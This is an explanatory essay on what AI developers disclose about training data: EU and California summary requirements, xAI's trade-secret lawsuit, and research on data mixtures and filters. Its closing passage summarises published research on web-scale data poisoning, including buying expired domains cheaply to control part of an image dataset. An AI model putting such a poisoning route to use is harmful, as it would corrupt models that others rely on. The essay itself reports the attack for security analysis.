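# Designing training data disclosures that inform safety analysis without revealing trade secrets

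## What training data is and what developers disclose about it

Training data is the material an AI model learns from, such as web pages, books, computer code, images and recorded conversations. Developers call all of it together the corpus. It largely determines what a model can know about and shapes much of its behaviour, so safety researchers outside the companies that develop models want to know what it contains. They want to predict how much hazardous knowledge a model holds, meaning knowledge that would help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a biological agent or a cyberattack. They also want to predict its dispositions, which are tendencies such as deceiving, flattering or refusing that show up across many situations, and any systematic lean in its political, moral or cultural judgements.

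Companies that build models disclose little about their training data, partly for commercial reasons. Choosing data well is hard and expensive, and publishing those choices would let competitors use them. Anyone designing a disclosure rule therefore has to find out whether some facts about the data would help safety analysts a lot without helping competitors much.

### How a corpus becomes a model

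The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, divides model development into stages. Developers and data workers first collect and clean the data. Pretraining comes next, and is the first and largest stage of training, using billions or trillions of examples. A language model takes in text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word, and tries to predict the next one. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

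Most of the text for pretraining comes from the web. A developer can run its own crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them, or start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Code comes from public repositories on sites such as GitHub. Developers also buy licences from news publishers and online platforms, and some use their customers' data. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists data from users of Google products alongside crawled pages, licensed data, material from Google's workforce and synthetic data, meaning data generated by an AI model.

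Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. The later stages, together called post-training, use different data to shape how the model answers and acts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples from one domain or of one kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer. In mathematics and programming, an automated checker can replace the human judge by testing whether an answer is right. Post-training can also use synthetic data. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, so the teacher's training data partly shapes the student, even though the student's developer may never have seen it.

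Developers first filter the data by deleting duplicates and using classifiers (small programs that score each document) to remove spam, harmful content and low-quality text. Filters also remove text that developers didn't mean to exclude. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, recount that earlier researchers found that the filters used to make C4, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl, had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities.

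Developers then choose a mixture, the proportions in which they combine different sources or kinds of data. These proportions need not match the amounts collected, so developers can emphasize a small source enough for it to have a large effect on training. Suppose a training run uses T tokens in total and source i has a share wᵢ of the mixture. The run draws wᵢ × T tokens from that source, and if the source holds only nᵢ tokens, the run passes over it wᵢ × T / nᵢ times. For example, if a reference work of 5 billion tokens has a 4.5% share of a 1-trillion-token run, the run draws 45 billion tokens from it, which takes nine passes.

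The finished model is a very large collection of weights and contains no list of the documents it was trained on. Researchers have got models to reproduce some training examples word for word, but nobody can read the whole corpus from the weights. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may therefore still come with almost no information about their training data.

### Records, sources and recipe

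A developer that declines to describe its training data may want to protect individual records, such as a forum post, a news article or a customer's conversation with a chatbot. It may want to hide its sources, such as which publishers sold it a licence or which sites its crawler visited. Or it may want to keep secret how it mixed and filtered the data and the order in which training used it.

Developers' reasons for withholding information depend on what kind it is. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) gives three reasons companies withhold data from people in a dispute with them: it is expensive to gather, they consider it proprietary, or the law protects it as private. Privacy is a reason to withhold records, but not the share of the corpus that is in French. The commercial reasons apply mostly to sources and recipe, where trade secret law is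 relevant. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A fact that everyone in the industry knows therefore cannot be one.

Google's *Search GenAI &lt;&gt; Gemini v3* (2024), an internal draft that the US Department of Justice has published as a court exhibit, gives an idea of how a developer describes a recipe internally. It proposes changing the pretraining data of a model for Google Search by restoring text that an earlier filter had removed, attaching anonymised search queries to selected documents, and perhaps adding YouTube videos. A competitor could understand each of these short instructions at once, though no competitor has Google's search queries to try the second one.

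Safety analysts seldom need the individual records in a training dataset. To judge whether a model is likely to have dangerous biological knowledge, it would help to know roughly how much advanced virology remained after filtering, which no single paper in the dataset can show. One exception is checking whether a safety test's questions were in the training data, which requires access to the text or to someone who has it. The names of sources are somewhat more useful than individual records because they give some indication of content, but Islam and Zaman point out that the name Common Crawl doesn't show which pages a developer kept or how it processed them.

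Aggregate figures would help safety analysts most. These are shares, counts or rates that describe all or part of the corpus without showing single documents, such as the share of each language, the amount of text on a given subject before and after filtering, or how often human raters preferred the answer that agreed with the user. These figures come from the training recipe, which is also what a competitor would most like to have. However, a competitor wants exact proportions, the working filter code and the training schedule, while an analyst may need only a rounded figure for what remained after filtering.

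### How disclosure has moved

Meta's disclosures about the training data for its Llama models, which Islam and Zaman use as their main example, went from specific to vague in about five months. In 2023, Meta's report on Llama 1 listed seven sources and their shares: 67% from Common Crawl, 15% from C4, 4.5% each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books, 2.5% from an archive of scientific preprints, and 2% from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The Llama 2 report, later that year, described the data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. Meta gave proportions again for Llama 3.1 in 2024, but only for broad categories: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, and 8% multilingual text. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 in 2025, according to Stanford University (2025).

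Copyright holders clearly learn less from the Llama 3.1 disclosure than from the Llama 1 disclosure. For safety analysts, the change is arguably neutral, because Llama 3.1's breakdown of training data by subject is the right kind of figure but far too coarse. "General knowledge" could include a great deal of virology or none.

The same drift appears in other model families. In their audit of October 2026, Islam and Zaman scored 41 entries (an entry is one release, or several variants that share documentation) against 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and both researchers then checked them against the documents. The mean score was 8.9. Among 24 pairs of successive releases, scores fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed level in 7. The Chinese developer DeepSeek scored 6 on three entries in a row, then 5, 4 and 3. A lower score does not prove that a developer withdrew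 information, because a later report also loses credit if it doesn't state that an earlier description still applies.

Developers disclose the size of their training data more readily than any other fact about it, and 37 of the 41 entries gave it. Size is also close to the least useful fact for safety analysis, since it doesn't show what the data contains. Only two entries met the criterion for language composition, and three met the one for domain composition, the breakdown by subject or type of site. The criteria are fairly strict. The language criterion requires developers to list every language that makes up at least 1% of the data, to two significant figures, and explain how they labelled them. Llama 3.1 got no credit for domain composition despite disclosing four categories, so some entries that missed the criteria still offer partial information. Outsiders could in principle measure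 the composition themselves for the 14 entries whose developers released their data and code. The other 27 offer the weights and little else, and none of them met the domain criterion.

The audit leaves out closed models, which nobody outside the company can download. The best measure for those is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from which Islam and Zaman took their criteria. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The companies averaged 15% on the five indicators about the properties of their data (size, languages, domains, outside access and whether others could replicate it), the lowest result in any area. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored zero on these five. The average was 31% on the indicators about how companies acquired their data, and only IBM named the sources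 it had licensed.

The index's overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two scores should be compared with some caution. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and the number of companies that submitted their own reports fell from 14 to 7. The evidence that disclosure about data is poor is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the decline.

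IBM met every indicator on data, and Wan and colleagues take the wide spread between companies as a sign that secrecy is largely a choice. This is partly convincing, but IBM may have had fewer trade secrets to reveal. It put the total cost of its model at $10 million, including $4 million for data processing, while Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

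Recent documents from the leading companies are no more specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a "proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets and synthetic data. It mentions deduplication and classification but doesn't give the sizes of the datasets or their shares of the mix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* names Common Crawl as a large public dataset and describes the others only in general terms. California and the European Union now require such summaries. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that they leave out critical parts of how datasets are created.

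### Reasons for and against disclosure

Bengio and colleagues accept that companies can legitimately limit what they share to protect intellectual property, keep a competitive advantage and make their models more secure. The security concern is presumably that someone who knows which sites feed a model could plant text there. But they write that secrecy can also hide bad practices, including the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. They add that researchers and auditors who know nothing about the data have a harder time assessing a model's safety, because the data strongly affects how the model behaves and experiments suggest that filtering it can keep some dangerous capabilities from developing. They make no policy recommendations in their report and do not say which of these considerations should take priority.

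The reasons also don't all concern the same information. Investigating a charge of unlicensed copying requires the names of sources, and sometimes records. The safety argument is for disclosing aggregate figures, while the competitive argument against disclosure is strongest for the exact recipe. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can separate these kinds of information in practice. There are four main positions on this question.

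Supporters of narrative summaries want developers to publish short prose descriptions of their training data, with few or no measured figures. Defenders of secrecy hold that any detail specific enough to be useful is a trade secret and should stay inside the company. Advocates of confidential audits would show the data, or detailed facts about it, to vetted examiners who publish only their conclusions. The fourth group wants developers to publish measured figures and protect them with disclosure control, the methods statistical offices use to release tables without revealing any one contributor's data.

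## The case for short public summaries written in words

Supporters of narrative summaries believe that developers can tell the public what a model learned from in a few pages of prose without revealing trade secrets. The European Union requires such summaries by law, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the reasoning and the form that developers must fill in. California has a similar law, AB 2013. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), an American nonprofit, joined 28 scholars and civil society groups in defending it in a July 2026 brief to a federal appeals court.

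The nonprofit compares a summary to an ingredient label. Developers have to state what kinds of data they used and where it came from, but they can keep their datasets, algorithms and source code secret. Parents can use the summary to find out whether a chatbot's developer used datasets known to contain images of child abuse, and a company in a regulated industry can use it to judge whether an AI product might expose it to lawsuits. Summaries should add little burden, because developers already keep track of this information and publish some of it in model cards, the documents that accompany a release.

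There is decent evidence that writing these summaries takes few resources. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, gave a B+ for transparency to SpeakLeash, an open collaboration that makes a Polish model. If a group like that can fill in the European form well, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can too.

A law that requires only plain facts is also easier to defend in American courts than one that requires answers to more searching questions. The courts apply a lenient test to laws that make a company give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its product, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that AB 2013 passes this test. A short summary can also leave room for further disclosure. The European Commission calls its template a "common minimal baseline" and includes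 boxes where developers can volunteer more.

The ingredient label is a slightly awkward comparison, though, because food labels include amounts. Manufacturers list ingredients in order of weight and print the grams of saturated fat, and brewers print the percentage of alcohol. The brief cites fat and alcohol labels among its precedents. A summary that names the ingredients but gives no amounts is much less informative than the labels its supporters have in mind.

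### The European template, field by field

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of all general-purpose AI models, including open ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Under Recital 107, in the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. The template for it should let developers answer in narrative form. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The European Commission also hopes researchers will use the summaries to study risks and harms, but it lists this fourth among five purposes.

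According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must use the template and publish the summary by the day they put a model on the EU market. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027. Since August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

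In the first part of the form, the developer ticks one of three ranges for the size of its training data in each modality (type of data, such as text or images). The ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. For images the boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion, and for audio and video they are 10,000 and 1 million hours. Ranges can be a sensible way to protect a figure, but the middle one for text spans a factor of 10,000 and the top one has no limit. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of published summaries, found six of 11 in the top range for text and five in the middle. Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were in the same top range as an open model with only 3 billion parameters. The developer counts the data after processing but before training, so the figure doesn't show how many times the model was trained on any of it.

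The next category is public datasets, which anyone can download free of charge. A developer must name each "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for its modality. If a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, of which 4 trillion come from public datasets, the threshold is 3% of 4 trillion, or 120 billion tokens. The developer could include a 100-billion-token collection of biology papers and describe it only in general terms, along with every other small dataset. Developers don't have to state the size of the datasets they name.

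The rules for private data are looser still. A developer that has licensed material from rights holders answers yes and ticks the modalities. The European Commission reasons that the rights holders signed the contracts, so they already know their material is being used. That makes sense for copyright, but safety analysts aren't party to the contracts and don't have that information. For private datasets from other suppliers, developers give names only if the names are already public.

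Developers must give the most detail about pages they scraped themselves. They name their crawlers, describe how the crawlers behave, give the dates of collection, and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content scraped. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The domain list is the most useful field for safety analysis because an analyst could sort the sites by subject and see whether, say, a large archive of biology preprints was among them.

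But the ranking reflects what the crawler collected before filtering, and developers don't have to give an amount for any site. A developer that takes all its web pages from Common Crawl also lists no domains, because text from there counts as a public dataset.

Developers state whether they trained on user data from conversations with the model or from their other products. They also name the models that generated any synthetic data, if those models are on the market. These names could help an analyst, because a model trained on another model's output partly resembles that model, which the analyst can test.

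The last part of the form covers processing, and it matters most for hazardous knowledge. Developers describe how they respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. The European Commission excludes "data selection practices" from this part. A published paper on how a virus spreads between mammals is normally lawful to read, and to copy into a filtered corpus under the same conditions as any other paper, so one developer could delete every such paper, another could keep them all, and both could fill in this part of the form in the same words. The first developer could mention its filter in an optional box.

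Paragraph 22 of the notice confirms that developers need not disclose the exact mix of their sources. An analyst with a perfectly completed form could learn whether a model was trained on audio, how recent its data is, which large public datasets and websites were used, and whether it was trained on another model's output. The form would not let the analyst work out how much of the data covered virology, what share of the text was in Arabic, or how often human raters preferred a flattering answer.

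### California's twelve topics

AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to provide a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers 12 topics. Developers must identify the sources or owners of their datasets and explain how the data serves the system's purpose. They must describe the types of data points and give their number, for which they may use general ranges. They must state whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains personal information or aggregate consumer information. They must also describe any cleaning or other modification and its purpose, disclose any use of synthetic data, and say when the data was collected and first used.

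The law's question about cleaning goes further than anything in the European form. A filter that removes virology papers modifies the dataset for a purpose, so an honest answer should mention it. But a developer could probably satisfy the law by writing that it filters for quality and safety, and the law has no question about how much text a filter removed.

In practice, disclosures have given little detail. Orr describes OpenAI's California disclosure as a list of broad categories (public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labelled data and user data) that doesn't tell copyright holders whether their work was included. Even so, xAI, which makes the Grok models, is challenging the law in court, arguing that it forces companies to disclose trade secrets.

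Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that these summaries could show whether a developer trained on datasets associated with suicidal thoughts among users, or curated its data to prevent such harm. It also argues that the burden on developers is trivial because the summaries are so general. I doubt the same summary can be both that informative and that general. A summary could reveal the use of a dataset in which researchers have found abuse images simply by naming it, but nobody could judge a developer's curation for mental health from a sentence or two about data cleaning.

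### What developers have published

The large developers were slow to use the form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that after the rules took effect in August 2025, OpenAI, Google and Mistral at first gave only brief descriptions in their model documentation. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from those three and from Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and found none. All six have since published some summaries.

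Three public summaries illustrate this format: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.

| Field | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro family |
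|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | None named |
| Main crawled domains | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services | Kinds of site, plus ".com, .org, and .net" | Educational, government, legal and research websites |
| Languages | "Strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of EU languages | Seven languages as examples, without shares | A breadth of languages "representative of the internet in general" |
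| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed models | Types of model, without names | The Gemini 3 family, plus possible unnamed models |
| Removal of illegal content | Measures that "may include" filters and classifiers | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking | A process that "may involve" filtering harmful content |

All three models fall in the top size range for text, but the summaries also contain more informative details. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on text and images only, while OpenAI also used audio and video for GPT-6 Astra. Part of Anthropic's corpus came from physical texts it had acquired. OpenAI names the models that generated much of its synthetic data, which gives an analyst a starting point.

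However, the three differ little on the subjects that matter most for safety. OpenAI and Google both mention "safety filtering", but neither names a hazardous field of knowledge that it filtered. Google's only examples of harmful content are pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material. Google's wording has also become weaker. In the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that its processing "involves" filtering harmful content case by case, but in the later EU summary it wrote only that it "may" do so. Google dated that summary July 2026, about eight months after Gemini 3 Pro went on sale, and used it for a series of models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a reader can't tell which data went into which model.

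### How the AI Accountability Lab grades the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades every summary it can find, using the method that Blankvoort and colleagues developed. They broke the template into separate pieces of information and wrote 242 metrics, each of which tests one thing, such as whether the developer gave contact details. An evaluator scores each metric as 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient) and multiplies the score by a weight for the metric's importance. A second person checks the scores. The calculation leaves out metrics that don't apply to a model.

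The metrics combine clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness into a transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension into a usefulness score. The Lab averages these across eight sections of the document and converts the results to letter grades.

The AI Accountability Lab's August report, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), covers 38 of the 39 summaries the Lab found. The Lab thought about 20 more were missing. Average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider listed the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires a list. Most named Common Crawl without saying which of its dated snapshots they used, so nobody could look up the pages.

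Coverage has improved since then. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, contained 80 summaries, 64 of which the Lab had graded. It also included 46 models for which the Lab could not find a summary, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary, but ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek now have them too.

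Quality has improved much less. Of the 64 graded summaries, 46 got a C or C+ for transparency, and 27 got a D+ or worse for usefulness. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have not scored above C+ on either measure. The best grades went mostly to smaller organisations such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Several of IBM's Granite models are listed as missing a summary, even though IBM met every data indicator in the 2025 transparency index, so a missing summary doesn't always mean that a company is secretive.

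The grades show fairly well how developers fill in the form, but they are a poor guide to how much a safety analyst would learn. Bria AI, which makes image models, got an A for usefulness in the first assessment, although it had trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. The correctness scores also call for caution. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary 84% for correctness and 40% for completeness, but the evaluators had no corpus to compare it with.

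### Orr's objection: contents without reasons

Orr argues that even a full list of the training data would not make developers accountable, because it wouldn't show why they chose it. Outsiders don't know how the big developers' crawlers decide which pages to collect first or how they discover new ones. Earlier research on crawlers suggests that these decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr also argues that documentation makes messy, improvised work look orderly in hindsight, which hides the points where developers could have chosen differently.

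This objection is strong if the aim is to hold someone responsible, but weaker if the aim is to predict what a model can do. An analyst who knew that a corpus still contained 2 billion tokens of advanced virology would have good grounds for concern, whatever the developer's reasons for keeping them. Knowing those reasons is more useful when the analyst wants to know whether the developer noticed the hazard, or what it is likely to do with its next model.

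Reasons are also harder to demand by law, at least in the United States. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology defends AB 2013 partly on the grounds that nobody disputes why developers clean data. The brief also distinguishes AB 2013 from a California social media law that the same appeals court rejected in 2024, because that law would have made companies reveal their opinions about their moderation policies and their reasons for them. Orr thinks that apparently dull decisions about cleaning data determine whose data gets in and who bears the harm. A disclosure law that required developers to give the reasons Orr wants might therefore lose the legal advantage of a plain factual label.

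### What better enforcement could fix

Defenders of summaries can reply that developers have not followed the rules yet, and that fines will change this. The AI Office is already investigating compliance, and much of what the Lab complains about is a failure to comply. The AI Office could require the missing summaries, the lists of domains and the names of large datasets, and it could make Anthropic name the marketed models that generated its synthetic data. The domain lists alone would be a real help to analysts.

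Other gaps come from the template itself, so fines can't close them. A developer can comply fully without disclosing its data mixture, the size of its licensed data or its filters on lawful text. The European Commission can revise the template and has promised to review it in light of experience, but it left these details out on purpose to protect trade secrets.

The first problem with prose itself is the lack of denominators. Anthropic contrasts languages with "relatively high numbers of speakers" with those with "comparably lower volumes (e.g., Basque, Breton, Korean)". Korean has tens of millions of speakers and Breton perhaps a few hundred thousand at most, so "lower volumes" may refer to speakers or to the amount of text. Even if it means text, readers can't tell whether Korean makes up 2% of the corpus or 0.02%, which a percentage would show in less space.

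Vague words also make it hard to compare models. OpenAI describes "substantial representation" of EU languages, while Google describes a breadth of languages "representative of the internet in general", so readers can't tell which covers EU languages more. Blankvoort and colleagues found that the narrative format made consistent assessment difficult because developers filled in the same fields so differently, and they recommend adding more structured questions. Hedged verbs are easier to fix, because the AI Office could refuse to accept "may include" when a developer knows whether it included the data.

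The most serious problem is that much of this prose is so vague that it could hardly be false. No discovery about GPT-6 Astra's corpus would refute the statement that it includes "a broad range" of online material. The field that required OpenAI to give its crawling dates is easier to check. OpenAI names GPTBot as its crawler and gives the collection period as about March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. There may be an innocent explanation, such as older pages collected by someone else, but the dates at least let an outsider see that an explanation is needed.

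Words can be just as checkable when they are specific. A former employee or an auditor could contradict the statement "We removed papers on making viruses more transmissible before pretraining," and a safety analyst would learn more from it about the biology in the training data than from any of the three summaries. The developer would have to publish a number to show how many of those papers the filter missed.

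## The case that useful detail is a trade secret

Defenders of secrecy argue that developers should not have to publish figures about their filters, or even name their sources, because this information would be more useful to competitors than to the public. xAI makes this argument in its lawsuit against AB 2013, California's training data law. *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes the complaint's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* (Swift, 2026) reports that xAI compares its data secrets to the formula for Coca-Cola.

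### How disclosure would help a rival

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in January, argues that a model stands out largely because of data the others lack, since any developer can collect text from obvious places. For legal text, for example, many developers would use court websites, but some might also use Justia, a legal information site, or the US Government Publishing Office, and one might assemble its own collection of legal briefs. xAI says that if it revealed sources like these, competitors would "immediately move to acquire the sources they are missing".

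xAI says the same of the size of its datasets, its cleaning methods and its mixture. A rival that knew the sizes could work out what it lacked. A description of the cleaning would show which data xAI thinks improves its models most. The mixture could be secret even if every ingredient were public, because a federal court in California has held that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret.

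xAI also describes how it keeps this information secret, as trade secret law requires. Its employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need, for as long as they need them. The company also runs security alerts and simulated breaches.

xAI adds that ordinary customers gain almost nothing from the summaries. They care about how well a model performs, which developers can report from tests, and they lack the expertise to judge a list of datasets. Competitors have that expertise. This argument leaves out researchers and journalists, who could interpret the data for everyone else.

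The claim about sources is the most convincing part. If a useful archive is for sale and only one developer has noticed it, publishing its name could end that developer's advantage within weeks. But the harm depends on whether rivals can get the data. It is well known in the industry that xAI can train on posts from X, the social network in the same corporate group. Rivals can't simply buy the same access, so naming X as a source tells them little they can use, however valuable the posts are.

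The claim that dataset size is a trade secret is much weaker. Most developers of open-weight models publish the figure, and xAI itself has given a range for Grok 4.5 on the European form. An exact total might tell a rival slightly more, but it wouldn't show which data to look for.

### What the courts have said so far

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025. It wants a permanent ban on enforcing the law, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block enforcement while the case continues.

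xAI's trade secret claim rests on the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the clause can protect trade secrets. xAI argues that forced publication is a taking in itself, because a trade secret loses its value once everyone knows it. Alternatively, it argues that the law is a "regulatory taking", a rule that reduces the value of property so much that the owner deserves compensation. For this second claim, courts weigh the economic damage, the nature and purpose of the government's action, and what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested.

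xAI also says that AB 2013 violates its right to free speech and is too vague to follow. The company complains that it can't tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages, or whether a plain yes is enough to answer the question about intellectual property.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes the order as accepting that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets". But the judge found xAI's pleading too general and abstract to show that the company would probably win. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* summarises the ruling as finding that xAI had not shown its datasets or methods to be uniquely sensitive compared with those of competitors. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that the free speech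 claim would succeed, but an injunction requires that success be likely.

A company protecting a secret has reason to describe it vaguely in public. That only partly explains the vagueness, because courts can receive confidential evidence under seal. xAI itself cites a protective order for training data in a copyright case against OpenAI. Such orders support xAI's view that the data is commercially valuable, but they also let the other side's lawyers and experts examine it.

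xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Its opening brief called Bernal's ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California replied in July that the law asks only for high-level facts about a product and that xAI had still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In September, xAI answered that naming only some of its sources could still show competitors which data to gather. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes this exchange and the hearing on 18 November, where Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

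The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November. Its ruling will settle only whether California can enforce the law against xAI for now. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until then, and the law remains in force.

### What a good mixture is worth

Research on data mixtures gives some of the specifics that the lawsuit lacks. A developer with m sources has to choose shares r₁, r₂, … rₘ that add up to 1. The usual measure of success is loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. Nobody can afford to train a full-size model on every plausible mixture, so developers run the search on small models:

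1. They train many small models, each on a different mixture.
2. They measure each model's loss on text they kept out of training, such as separate samples of code, mathematics and news.
3. They fit a formula that predicts loss from the shares.
4. They use the formula to find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss, and train the large model on it.

Ye, Liu, Sun and colleagues proposed one such formula in *Data Mixing Laws* (2024). The loss on domain i is

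Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … + tᵢₘrₘ)

The researchers estimated c, k and t from the small models' results. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that changing the mixture can't remove, and kᵢ sets the scale of the rest. Each tᵢⱼ measures how source j affects domain i. If a larger share of code lowers the loss on mathematical text, for example, the t for that pair is negative. Shares must add up to 1, so more code means a smaller share for other sources, and the developer has to decide how much each domain matters. The researchers combined this formula with others that predict how loss falls as models grow and train for longer.

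Researchers tested the method on a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), trained on 100 billion tokens. It did about as well as a model trained on the default mixture for 48% more steps, so the better mixture saved about a third of the training. On a $100 million run, that saving would be worth about $32 million, though nobody has shown publicly that the gain holds for the largest models.

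An earlier method, *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham, Dong and colleagues, 2023), used a small model with 280 million parameters to set each source's share of the training data for a model with 8 billion. It gave more weight to sources on which the small model lagged furthest behind a reference model. The large model's average accuracy on a set of tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mixture, and it matched the default mixture's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps.

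These searches soon took little compute. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng, Muennighoff and colleagues, 2024) trained 512 models, each with 1 million parameters, on 1 billion tokens each, and used the results to predict a good data mixture for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 25 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the 512 small runs together used about 2% as much compute as the large run. The predicted mixture beat one chosen by hand.

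More recent work has made the search finer and easier to repeat. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang, Fu and colleagues at Nvidia and elsewhere, 2025) grouped web pages by meaning instead of by source, then searched for the best mixture of the groups. A 1-billion-parameter model trained further on 400 billion tokens of that mixture beat Meta's Llama 3.2 model of the same size by 2.0%. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune, Busbridge and colleagues, 2025) added model size and training length to the formula, so a few small runs can predict the best mixture for a much larger one.

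*Olmix* (2026), by Chen, Murray, Heineman and colleagues, presents a method for updating the training mix as developers add and revise datasets. The method recalculates only the dataset shares that a change affects. Over five rounds of changes, it matched a full new search with 74% less computation, and the resulting models scored 11.6% better on test tasks than models trained without any mixing.

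This research supports xAI's claim that mixtures are valuable, but it also shows that their value to a rival is smaller than the headline gains. Most of those gains are measured against a default or unoptimised mixture, and xAI's main competitors surely optimise theirs already. A leaked mixture would give them only the difference between xAI's result and their own, and save them the cost of a search. They also have different data. If 8% of xAI's mixture is code it has filtered itself, that may be the wrong share for a rival with more code of lower quality.

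The published experiments leave an important gap because they use far smaller models than Grok. The largest developers may spend much more on testing mixtures, and may have found gains that don't appear in small models. xAI could reasonably argue that a competitor would save a lot by skipping those experiments, but it hasn't published an estimate of the savings.

Filters are probably easier to copy than proportions. Penedo and colleagues, in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), had a language model grade about 460,000 web pages for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, and used it to select pages from a huge web corpus. A model trained on the selected pages scored 37% on a broad test of academic knowledge and 57% on a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for a model trained on the corpus without this filter. Anyone with a web crawl can run the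 same classifier on it, so a secret filter that worked better than the published ones would be valuable to a rival.

### How detail could help an attacker

The security argument for secrecy is separate from the commercial one. It concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where a developer will collect it. Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that this can be cheap. Some public image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains had expired. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the images in either of two well-known datasets.

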